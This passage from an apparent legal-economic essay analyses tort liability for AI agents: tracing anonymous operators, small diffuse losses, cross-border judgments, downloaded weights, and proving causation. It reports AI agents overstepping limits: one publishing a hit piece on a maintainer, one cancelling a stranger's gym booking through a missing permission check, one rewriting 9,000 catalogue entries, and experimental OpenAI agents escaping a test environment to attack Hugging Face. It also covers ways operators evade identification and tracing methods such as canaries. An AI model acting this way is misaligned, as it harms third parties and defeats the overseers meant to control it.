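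The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. They called the project a social experiment and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. Much of their supervision consisted of messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything the agent did. The operator then deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

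An operator who was not trying to hide might have used a similar set-up, because the separate machine protected the operator's personal data. Krebs on Security (2026) describes careful isolation as essential to securing an agent, so following good security advice can make an operator harder to identify.

An anonymous confession also can't establish what happened. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human had been posing as an agent. People do pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that claimed more than a million of them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* describes a huge amount of obviously human activity there, and Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University estimate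 that 54 per cent of the activity was human. Who wrote the attack would matter in court, because a person who wrote it would have harmed Shambaugh deliberately, while the operator of an agent that wrote it unprompted might only have been careless.

Even when victims trace an attack to a computer, its owner may be the wrong person to sue. Krebs on Security reports that hundreds of servers running AI agents were open to outsiders, and that an intruder could take one over and filter what its owner saw. The owner may have been careless to leave the server open, but that is a different wrong from ordering the attack.

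### A lost place at the gym

In the Australian gym case, the operator told the story himself. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude to book him into a popular class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the place of the person at the top while testing what the booking software allowed. The software checked for permission when a user booked a class or joined a list for somebody else, but not when a user cancelled somebody else's place, so the agent could remove the other person but couldn't put them back.

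This account comes from Andrew and his agent's messages, which ABC News reported in August 2026 and The Next Web retells. The booking company would not discuss the details. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), relies on the same ABC report but describes the removal as an unintended way of doing what the user had asked. The order of events could affect Andrew's liability, because asking an agent to jump a queue more obviously risks this sort of trouble than asking it to book a class.

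The booking company could presumably trace the cancellation, since the agent used Andrew's account. But nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place, so they had no reason to ask who cancelled it. Even if they had found out, few people would hire a lawyer over a place in a queue.

### When the search costs too much

Victims may also drop much larger claims, because they must pay for the search before they know what the operator owns. Suppose an unknown person's agent does $400,000 of damage. Tracing the operator would cost $15,000, and a trial would cost another $30,000. If the operator could pay in full, a victim who won would have $370,000 left after trial costs, so the search would be worthwhile even with a 5 per cent chance of success. If the operator had only $50,000, the victim would have $20,000 left, and the search would need a better than 75 per cent chance of success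 to be worthwhile.

The victim doesn't know whether the operator is rich or poor. If the victim thinks that nine in ten operators have $50,000 and the tenth can pay in full, searching is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 27 per cent. A rich operator therefore benefits when most other operators are poor and victims can't tell them apart.

### Judgments that stop at the border

A court can often hear a claim against a foreign operator who has caused harm in its territory, but it can't seize a bank account abroad. The victim has to ask a court in the operator's country to enforce the judgment, or bring the case there. Weil notes that judgments against foreign AI developers may be hard to enforce if the developers have few assets where the injuries occur, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

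One such treaty, the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, binds the European Union and the United Kingdom, among others. It suits AI agents badly because it excludes defamation and privacy claims, and its main route for enforcing judgments over other accidents covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property. Even then, the act that directly caused the harm must have taken place in the country that gave the judgment. If an operator abroad runs an agent that corrupts a database, a court might decide that data is not tangible property and that the operator acted at home. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, so foreign courts might refuse to enforce Weil's near-miss damages too. Countries can still enforce such judgments under their own laws, but some have laws that restrict enforcement instead. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 American statute, stops US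 courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech, unless the defendant would have lost in an American court too.

A judgment is easier to enforce against a foreign company that sells access to its models, because a local court can seize payments from its customers. A company that only publishes models for download may own nothing in the victim's country, and an individual operator usually owns nothing there. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive partly solves this problem by letting an injured person claim from the importer or the maker's EU representative when a product's maker is outside the EU.

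In the purchasing-agent case, the supplier can easily find the two owners, because their agent logged in with a password the supplier had given their firm. The scaffold's volunteers would be much harder to pursue. They use pseudonyms and are abroad, so the supplier would have to identify them and then sue them one by one in their own countries, probably for very little money. The EU directive would not help, since it compensates only individuals and exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

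### Downloaded models and missing records

A developer can record each request to a model it hosts, but it cannot record how people use a model after they download its weights (the numbers that training produces). If a criminal uses a downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to show that the criminal used that particular model. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer may therefore face fewer successful claims if it publishes the weights, even though doing so makes misuse more likely.

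Suppose publishing the weights would triple the expected harm from misuse but make it much harder to prove which model an attacker had used.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected harm | $10 million | $30 million |
| Share of harm for which victims can identify the model | 80% | 10% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $8 million | $3 million |
| Expected damages under negligence, if courts consider only publication careless | $0 | $3 million |

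Under strict liability, the developer would save $5 million by publishing, although publishing adds $20 million of harm. Ramakrishnan accepts that the missing records also help the developer under negligence, but says it must weigh that advantage against a greater risk that a court will find it careless for choosing the more dangerous release without a good reason. On these figures, publishing would leave the developer $3 million worse off under negligence.

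So Ramakrishnan is right that liability discourages publishing the weights, but the penalty is small. Victims suing for negligence must also show whose model the attacker used, so the developer would still publish if it gained more than $3 million from it. The argument also depends on hosting being legally safe. A court might decide that the safeguards on the hosted model were careless too, and the developer would then owe the full $8 million in expected damages. If the developer thought the chance of this was above 37.5 per cent, publishing would be cheaper than hosting, even if a court was certain to call publishing careless.

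The problem arises mainly when the operator is unknown. An operator the victim has found can usually say which model the agent ran on, and has a reason to, because the developer could then be made to pay part of the damages. Police might also find the model on an attacker's computer. Ramakrishnan identifies an incentive but doesn't show that any developer has acted on it. Developers have other reasons to publish weights, such as letting outside researchers study a model, and a court would have to consider them.

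### Ways to tie an agent to a person

In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make a platform disclose who is behind an account. Many courts first require notice to the account holder and some evidence for the claim, following *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision. These requirements prevent companies from unmasking their critics with baseless lawsuits. In the maintainer case, GitHub might have been able to supply an email address and network addresses. Those might have led to the company that rented out the server, and its billing records might have contained a name. This method intrudes little on privacy because it exposes one account, after a judge has looked at the claim. But each step may require another court order, and companies delete old records. Operators can also avoid being identified by connecting through an anonymising network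 and paying in cryptocurrency.

Companies that sell access to models could check their customers' identities in advance. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the link between an AI's actions and a human "thin identity", and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. But knowing every customer doesn't show which one ran a particular agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to identify that customer while the agent is still active. The affected party puts a distinctive marker, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent's next request carries the marker to the company that hosts the model, which can then look up the account that sent the request.

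A canary might have worked on MJ Rathbun, which read and answered comments on GitHub for days. Switching between models would not have hidden the agent, although Shambaugh might have had to ask several companies. The loss of privacy is greater than with a court order, because every customer has to prove their identity to a company that may also hold their private conversations. Some operators would use borrowed or stolen identities. Agents may help with the deception. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* mentions one that created fake identities to trick people into installing malicious code. People who download a model and run it at home never have to open an account with its developer.

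Another approach is to give each agent an identifier, like a car's number plate. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an identifier may prove that an agent was involved without showing who is responsible for it, so it proposes tying each registered agent to a legal person. It also describes Werbach's proposal to give legal protections to deployers who register. Operators probably need some incentive to register, because registering makes them easier to sue. But if the protections reduce what registered operators owe, they also reduce those operators' reason to take care. Identifier systems are at an early stage, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists cost, tampering and circumvention among the unsolved problems.

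A public register would let every website learn who owned the agents that visited it, which could deter people from using agents for sensitive but harmless purposes. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system, which they helped to build, that tries to avoid this. The Ministry of Public Security knows people's identities and the State Information Center knows which agents belong to each pseudonym, but neither can link a person to an agent on its own. Websites and businesses see neither set of records. An authority must obtain both by legal process to identify an operator.

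This protects operators from companies much better than from the state. He and colleagues acknowledge that a government able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, since only institutional rules keep the two halves apart. They also acknowledge that an operator could register an agent in the name of a straw person who isn't really responsible for it. The system records an agent's signature only when the service the agent is using requests one. The gym's software didn't check whether users were allowed to cancel other people's places, so it might not have checked an agent's credentials either.

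Arbel and colleagues propose placing AI agents inside companies called A-corps, which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and the law would attribute an action to the company only if the action carried that certificate. This should work well for contracts and loans, because the other party can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate. The scheme is less suited to accidents, because an agent can corrupt a catalogue or publish an insult without anyone's agreement. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they propose legal mandates, but the state would still have to find operators who ignored the mandates.

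Curtis Karnow's 1996 article *Liability for Distributed AI* proposed a "Turing Registry" that would pay victims without requiring them to prove that a particular program was legally responsible for the injury. The registry would compensate people who couldn't find the operator, much as some countries' funds pay the victims of hit-and-run drivers, but it wouldn't make an unidentified operator more careful.

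A court order might well have been enough to identify MJ Rathbun's operator, who rented a server and used several companies' models, and so had probably given payment details to some of these providers. Someone running a downloaded model on a home computer through an anonymising network could evade all these methods. Shambaugh warns that open models on personal computers are already widespread. But most careless operators won't go to that trouble, because they don't expect their agents to hurt anyone. Better identification should therefore do more to make hobbyists careful than to stop people who set out to cause harm.

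## Harms spread thinly, and harms the law does not compensate

An operator can be rich, easy to find and within reach of the courts and still have nothing to fear from a lawsuit, because nobody its agent has harmed has a claim worth bringing. Harm is diffuse if it falls on so many people, or so indirectly, that no victim has good reason or legal standing to sue. (Standing is the right to bring a case, which usually requires a distinct loss of one's own.)

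Harm can go uncompensated in three ways. Each person may lose too little to justify the cost of suing. The loss may be of a kind that courts generally don't compensate, such as a purely financial one. Or the harm may be to something everyone relies on, such as trust in online information, so that nobody has a separate loss to claim for. If the law gives no claim to a stranger cheated out of their savings, the injurer's incentives are the same as if the loss had been spread thinly across many people.

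Catastrophes also have many victims, but each loss is large enough to sue over. Suppose one accident kills 10,000 people whose families could each claim $1 million, and a faulty agent takes $20 from each of 500 million people. Both cause $10 billion of harm. The families have good reason to sue, and their main risk is that the company will run out of money. Nobody sues over $20, even if the company has $100 billion. Compulsory insurance could help the families but not the people who lost $20, because a liability insurer pays only when somebody makes a claim.

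### Small losses to many people

Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops wrongly withholds $20 from each of 500,000 shoppers, $10 million in all. A lawsuit costs $5,000, and in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a shopper who sued and won would end up $4,980 worse off. Small-claims courts are cheaper, but even if one shopper in a thousand used them, the operator would pay only $10,000. The threat of damages therefore gives the operator no reason to run a $50,000 test that would catch the fault.

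A class action lets one victim sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Lawyers usually pay for the case in return for a share of the winnings, so a $10 million claim is worth bringing even if it costs $2 million. In October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over its collection of children's data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also describes four suits filed that week by private individuals who say OpenAI's products harmed them. People with serious injuries can afford to sue on their own, but few parents would do so over their child's data.

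A court must approve the class before a class action can go ahead. For damages claims in federal court, the questions the victims share must outweigh those that differ. The refund error would probably pass, because one fault cost everyone the same amount. A class of people whom an agent had talked into bad purchases would be harder to approve, because each conversation was different and each buyer might have to show what the agent said and that they believed it. Agents make it easy to tailor a message to each person, so this obstacle will probably matter more for agents than it did for junk mail.

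Some members of a class may also have no loss that a court recognises. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses. The same problem would arise if an AI agent put false entries in thousands of people's records and nobody had yet read those entries.

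Companies can prevent class actions by making customers agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011, in a case over a mobile phone charge of about $30. Two years later it enforced another against merchants who would each have needed expert evidence costing hundreds of thousands of dollars to recover less than $40,000. These clauses generally bind only people who have agreed to them, so they protect a developer much better against claims by its users than against claims by other people. Lawyers have also learned to file thousands of arbitration claims at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, with fees of about $9.5 million.

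Most class actions that get past these obstacles end in a settlement, which may be far smaller than the harm. Lawyers entitled to a quarter of the money might prefer a quarter of $3 million now to years of expensive work for a quarter of $10 million. Victims often have to apply for their share, and the Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that about 4 per cent of the people notified had done so. If the company can keep the unclaimed money, a $10 million settlement may cost it $400,000 plus legal fees.

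Making a company pay for harm can deter it whether or not the victims receive the money. Shavell points out that if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused and victims bore their own losses, both would have the right incentives to take care and to limit risky activities. No ordinary liability rule achieves this, because compensating victims in full weakens their reasons to avoid risk. Public authorities could therefore deter small, widespread harms by collecting penalties.

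### Losses that courts don't compensate

In the purchasing-agent case, 3,000 of the supplier's customers lost about $40 each, or $120,000 in total. A class action could make it affordable to sue the two owners, but it would probably fail because the customers suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to their own person or property. American courts usually reject negligence claims for such loss.

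The leading case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and a company that had hired the ship couldn't use it during the repairs. The Supreme Court rejected the company's claim because the ship belonged to somebody else. The catalogue likewise belonged to the supplier, not the customers. The customers might get their money back from the supplier under their contracts, and the supplier might then add $120,000 to its own claim against the owners. That would combine 3,000 small claims into one large one, but only if the customers complained and a court treated the catalogue as property.

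A similar rule applies to people who lose money by trusting a careless statement. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a company's misleading accounts, which its accountants had carelessly approved. New York's highest court decided that the accountants owed no duty of care to a lender with whom they had no special relationship.

Ramakrishnan applies these rules to an agent that defrauds a stranger after its user tells it to keep an online business profitable. The user didn't order or know about the fraud, so the stranger can't easily sue the user for deceit, and software can't commit a tort. The developer may have been careless in training or testing the model, but the law treats it like the accountants in *Ultramares*, because it has carelessly caused a stranger to lose money. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" because almost everyone would think a careless developer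 should pay, yet the stranger has no claim against it.

The stranger may still be able to recover the money from the user, because the law often makes people return what they have gained through someone else's fraud. That won't help if the user has spent the money and gone bankrupt. Having to return the money also gives the user little reason to supervise the agent, since it leaves the user no worse off than if the fraud had never happened.

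Emotional distress creates another gap. American courts allow negligence claims for it in only a few situations, such as when someone sees a close relative killed or narrowly escapes injury themselves. A New Jersey court even rejected a claim by vegetarians after a restaurant had served them meat. A child whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversations may therefore have no negligence claim for severe distress. (The European Union's revised product liability rules cover medically recognised psychological harm, but not pure economic loss.)

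Ramakrishnan also considers a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything. The company spends heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself, but it has no remedy under tort law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, lets some victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software.

### A duty not to release an agent that commits fraud

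Ramakrishnan thinks courts would go too far if they closed these gaps by requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing any economic loss or distress. A developer could then owe damages for withdrawing a model that users had become attached to. Even a duty limited to fraud might expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil defrauded someone online.

Ramakrishnan instead proposes requiring developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. Narrower duties might apply to others, such as a testing company that badly botched its checks for fraud. Victims would still have to prove negligence, but a careless developer could no longer escape liability just because the loss was purely financial.

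The best support for this proposal comes from *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely economic, but the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even more closely connected to the wrong, because it made the agent rather than hiring it. Tests have also shown that models can be deceptive. But if liability depends on what the developer knew, it may prefer not to run such tests. A court can reduce that incentive by asking what the developer should have known.

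Ramakrishnan also relies on developers' voluntary promises to governments that they would guard against such behaviour. This argument is weaker because most victims will never have heard of the promises, and basing liability on such promises could discourage companies from making more.

The proposal would cover the fraud but not an honest mistake. In the purchasing-agent case, the model changed part numbers to correct apparent errors. A human clerk who made the same mistake would probably not have committed a crime, so the 3,000 customers would still have no claim.

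### Harm to shared conditions

Suppose agents fill shopping sites with convincing fake reviews, and people stop trusting reviews. Shoppers spend longer checking what they buy, and honest sellers lose business, but no seller can show which sales it lost or whose agents were responsible. A class action would not help these shoppers and sellers, because it can only combine losses that people can identify.

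The same problem could arise in financial markets. If trading agents at many firms ran on the same model, they might all sell at once in response to the same news. Savers would lose money, but each firm would have made only a lawful sale, too small to move the market much by itself.

Regulators have some experience with harms spread across many people. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by using automated software to place large orders that he meant to cancel. He agreed to pay about $38.6 million. Researchers still dispute how much he contributed, but the regulators did not have to show which investors had lost money because of him.

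Agents that hack other companies can also impose costs on people they never attack. California's Attorney General argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If 100,000 businesses each spent $500 on extra security, they would spend $50 million in total. But a business that nobody has attacked would struggle to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative future harm.

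### Why courts limit recovery

Suppose a careless captain hits a bridge with his ship and closes it for a month. The bridge's owner can sue for the repairs, but commuters also lose time, shops lose customers, and factories waiting for parts lose money, as do the factories' customers. Courts worry that if they allowed some of these claims, they would have no clear place to stop, and a moment's carelessness could lead to almost unlimited liability. They also worry that the damages could be far out of proportion to the captain's carelessness. Economists add that some of these losses are other people's gains, so adding them up overstates society's total loss. For example, if drivers shop on their own side of the river while the bridge is closed, shops there gain business that shops on the other side lose.

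These reasons are weak when an agent defrauds someone. The victim dealt with the agent directly, and payment records usually show how much the agent took. The total could be enormous if the same flaw affected millions of copies of a model, but a court could still calculate it. A developer that charges for each request also earns more as the risk grows, unlike the accountants in *Ultramares*, who earned one fee however many lenders read their work.

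The reasons are much stronger for losses further down the chain. A wrong part number can delay a repair, which can close a café, which can cost its staff a day's pay. Making the two owners liable for all of this would add almost nothing to deterrence, because they can't even pay the supplier. Making the developer liable would have more effect, but courts would still have to decide how far down the chain liability extended. Courts can't calculate any individual's loss from fake reviews or market panics, but a regulator can set a penalty or forbid the conduct without doing so.

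### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

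Florida sued OpenAI in June over the dangers of ChatGPT. Eight more states sued in October, and Texas followed nine days later. California sued in November over the escaped agents. No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

States can sue over harms that no private claimant could easily prove. The Florida Attorney General, for instance, alleges that ChatGPT has caused users to lose critical thinking skills. California and Florida also rely on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by everyone, such as blocking a public road. A private person can normally sue for public nuisance only if they have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, but a state doesn't need to show this.

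States can also demand evidence before they sue, and a company's arbitration agreements with its customers don't bind the states. California used subpoenas to investigate OpenAI, but it complains that the company sent little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and cooperated with the state.

A court order may also prevent harm that nobody could pay for. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. Such approval would work even if the worst possible accident left no one to sue, but only if the expert can tell whether a model is safe.

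Money penalties are a poor match for the harm. California is asking for $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court treated each of 80 escapes as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Neither figure measures the harm, and a company can't easily predict which it will face.

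Most of the states' claims also concern what OpenAI told its customers. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded statements about safety. A company whose servers an agent attacks may never have read those statements, and a developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue on these grounds. Iowa therefore brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and California's nuisance claim also targets that testing.

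The nuisance claim is uncertain. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against an opioid maker, reasoning that nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. A California appeals court took a broader view in 2017, when it held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint. California's case against OpenAI may also be easier than Oklahoma's against the drug company, because California's complaint is about dangerous experiments as well as products.

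A successful suit directly binds only the company that loses or settles. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children, but its rivals did not have to adopt the same safety measures, as Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI now wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but a developer that pays for better safeguards alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. But the size of Meta's settlement gives its rivals a reason to be careful before a state sues them.

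That threat is much weaker for small operators. Attorneys general have limited staff and often want cases that voters will notice. Texas's attorney general was running for the Senate when he sued OpenAI. If an obscure company's agent caused $10 million of small losses and the company saw a 1 per cent chance of a public suit for the full amount, its expected payment would be $100,000. A state would have even less reason to pursue the two owners of the purchasing agent over $120,000 that they couldn't pay.

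## Proving causation through models, scaffolds and tools

A state can collect a penalty without tracing anyone's loss, but a victim who wants damages must prove that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. With an AI agent, a model, a scaffold and several tools may come between that conduct and the harm. The causation gap is the difference between what a victim must prove about causation and what the available evidence can show. If the gap is wide, even a rich company that victims can easily find and have good reason to sue may never pay damages.

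In the purchasing-agent case, the supplier would have to establish three links.

| Link | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From careless act to model behaviour | Why did the model generate a command to edit the catalogue? | The developer's training and test records; the conversion tool's faulty table |
| From model behaviour to agent action | Why did the command run? | The scaffold's log on the owners' computer; the permissions attached to the password |
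| From action to damage | What did 9,000 changed part numbers cost? | The supplier's own records |

The supplier can prove the damage most easily. Its records should show when the part numbers changed and which password was used. It can't claim for losses it would have suffered anyway, such as those from the one order in fifty it might normally fill with the wrong part. The owners could argue that a careful supplier would have noticed the problem before the sixth day, but a court would usually reduce the damages for that rather than reject the claim.

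The scaffold's log should show why the command ran. If the log contains both the model's output and the command that followed, anyone can see, without understanding the model, that the scaffold carried out what the model wrote. If the owners kept no log, they could suggest that a person had used their password.

How much the supplier must prove depends on whom it sues. The developer's carelessness affected what the model generated, so the supplier must prove all three links to hold the developer liable. The scaffold maker carelessly let commands run without approval, so the supplier can hold it liable without proving why the model issued the command.

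### What careful conduct would have changed

Several parties count as causes under the but-for test. If the conversion tool had not shifted a column, the supplier's system would have accepted the order and the model would have had nothing to correct. The harm also would not have happened without the developer, the scaffold's volunteers, the owners or the supplier, which issued the password. Several people can cause one accident and courts can divide the damages, so having many causes is not a problem in itself.

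Tortious-aspect causation is harder to prove because it requires showing that the loss would not have happened without the careless part of the conduct. The volunteers contributed to the accident by writing the scaffold, but writing a scaffold is not careless. If their carelessness was leaving out an approval step, the supplier must show that an owner would have refused the edit. An owner who had approved the last 200 requests without reading them would probably have approved this one too, in which case the volunteers' carelessness did not cause the loss.

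The supplier has to show only that careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that this standard is much lower than in some legal systems, where the threshold approaches 90 per cent. But it makes liability all or nothing, so a claimant with a 60 per cent chance of being right recovers everything and one with a 40 per cent chance recovers nothing.

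On the earlier figures, poor evidence about causation makes the two owners more careful. They stop reading the agent's orders if a court can tell which accidents reading would have prevented. If it can't tell, the supplier can argue after any accident that reading would probably have prevented it, because reading prevents three accidents in five. Owners who hadn't read the orders would then lose their $50,000 after every accident, which makes reading worth the effort.

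It has the opposite effect on the developer choosing between safety regimes. If the law requires the advanced regime (a 0.5 per cent risk) and the developer adopts only the basic one (1 per cent), complying would have prevented only half of the catastrophes. A 50 per cent chance is not "more likely than not", so the developer owes nothing. It saves $40 million by staying with the basic regime, and would make the same choice whether it had $5 billion or $500 billion. If the advanced regime cut the risk to 0.4 per cent instead, it would prevent 60 per cent of the catastrophes, and a developer that kept the basic regime would be liable for every catastrophe, including those the advanced regime would not have prevented.

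Real cases won't be this neat, since nobody knows the risk of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point and courts are wary of deciding a case on statistics alone. But the same problem can arise with any precaution that prevents fewer than half of the accidents. Even if the precaution is well worth its cost, a company that omits it may escape liability every time, unless other evidence shows that the precaution would have worked in a particular case.

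Herbosch finds a similar difficulty in suing deployers. Even if a deployer was careless to rely on an agent at all, the alternative was usually to have a person do the work, and that person might also have made a mistake. This argument is stronger for ordinary errors than for strange ones. A person ordering parts by hand might have chosen the wrong part, but almost certainly would not have rewritten 9,000 entries in somebody else's catalogue.

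### The test that nobody ran

Weil argues that it will be difficult to hold AI developers liable for negligence because the injured person must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, a requirement called tortious-aspect causation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI model that gives someone physically dangerous advice. Even if the injured person proves that the developer was careless to release the model after too little testing, they must still prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have held the model back or added a safeguard. Nobody ran the extra tests, so there are no results to show the court.

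To prove this against the developer in the purchasing-agent case, the supplier would have to show four things:

1. More testing would have revealed that the model sometimes edits other companies' records without permission.
2. The developer would have considered this serious enough to fix before release.
3. The fix would have worked in general.
4. It would also have worked on that Friday night, with a garbled price list and a password that allowed the edit.

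If each of these is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, all four together are only 41 per cent likely. The supplier could have good evidence on every point and still fail to prove its case. Juries seldom multiply probabilities, and many would find each step convincing and decide for the supplier. But a judge could end the case before it reached a jury.

The opacity of AI models explains only part of the difficulty. The supplier must also show that the developer's managers would have acted on a bad test result, and the best evidence may be how they treated earlier warnings. If they had released other models despite similar results, the developer could argue that one more test would have changed nothing. That would make the developer look more careless but weaken the proof that too little testing caused the loss. The supplier would do better to accuse the developer of releasing an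 unsafe model, because it would then only have to show what would have happened if the developer had held the model back.

The causation requirement can also discourage testing. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's test records may help claimants prove that its product caused harm and that it knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. A company that tests less leaves claimants with less evidence, but it also gives up the defence of citing thorough testing as proof of reasonable care.

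Weil proposes strict liability, under which the injured person need not show what more testing would have achieved. Herbosch sees the same advantage in strict product liability, which requires proof that the defect caused the harm but not that the developer could have prevented it. Under either rule, the supplier would no longer need its list of four, but it would still have to show that the model generated the command. Victims of a cyberattack would still have to show whose model the attacker used.

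Ramakrishnan agrees that tortious-aspect causation is a more serious concern than the general complaint that AI is opaque, but replies that courts have often eased the burden of proof when it would otherwise shut out a whole class of deserving claimants.

### When somebody else acts in between

An intervening act is something another person does between the defendant's conduct and the harm. It can relieve the defendant of liability, especially if the defendant had no reason to expect it. If the scaffold had asked for approval and an owner had clicked "yes", the developer might argue that the owner's approval was an intervening act. Tesla made this kind of argument after an accident involving a semi-autonomous car.

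Herbosch doubts that the argument will matter much for AI, because American courts can hold a defendant liable for making another person's carelessness possible. Herbosch adds that if the defence succeeded, it would encourage developers to design products that draw attention to users' mistakes instead of preventing harm. This is convincing in the case of the owner who clicked to approve, since anyone who designs an approval button should expect people to press it without reading.

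The argument is weaker when the other person commits a deliberate crime. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

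A defendant in California can't use an AI system's autonomy as a defense, but *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this rule is narrow. The statute still allows evidence about causation, what the defendant could have foreseen and other people's share of the blame. A developer can therefore argue that a user misused the agent or that the harm would have happened anyway.

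Several agents can also cause the same harm independently. Suppose another customer's agent makes the same faulty edit to the supplier's catalogue at the same moment. Each customer can say that the catalogue would have been ruined without its own agent, so under the but-for test neither caused the damage. Courts generally avoid this result by treating both as causes, as they do when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. But if one edit arrived first, the other changed nothing and caused no damage. Agents can act within fractions of a second of each other, so proving which edit came first may depend on whether two computers' clocks agree.

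The rule for merged fires helps less when the alternative cause never operated. Suppose a criminal uses one developer's model for a cyberattack but could have used a rival's model just as well. The developer can argue that with better safeguards, the criminal would simply have used the rival's model. If the criminal had chosen the rival's model, the rival could have made the same argument. If courts accepted it, each developer could escape liability because the other was careless too, even though the attack would have failed if both had been careful.

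### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Causation is hardest to prove when it runs through a person's own decision. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork, and that it later encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents how he felt.

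The chat history records what ChatGPT wrote, so the court doesn't have to work out what the model did. But the parents must still show that a more carefully designed product would have responded differently, and that those responses would have prevented Adam's death.

OpenAI denies that its product caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it told the court that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports that the company also blames Adam's misuse of the platform. Ramakrishnan quotes the company's further defence that it thoroughly tested GPT-4o before releasing it, including for its effects on users' mental health.

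Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to the but-for test but don't settle it. A defendant can be liable for harming someone who was already vulnerable, and its conduct need not be the only cause. The parents would have to show that Adam probably would not have died when he did if ChatGPT had responded differently.

OpenAI presents the 100 directions to seek help as evidence that the chatbot tried to protect Adam. His parents could reply that software that detected the danger so often could also have ended the conversations or alerted an adult. But they would then need evidence that one of those steps would have saved him.

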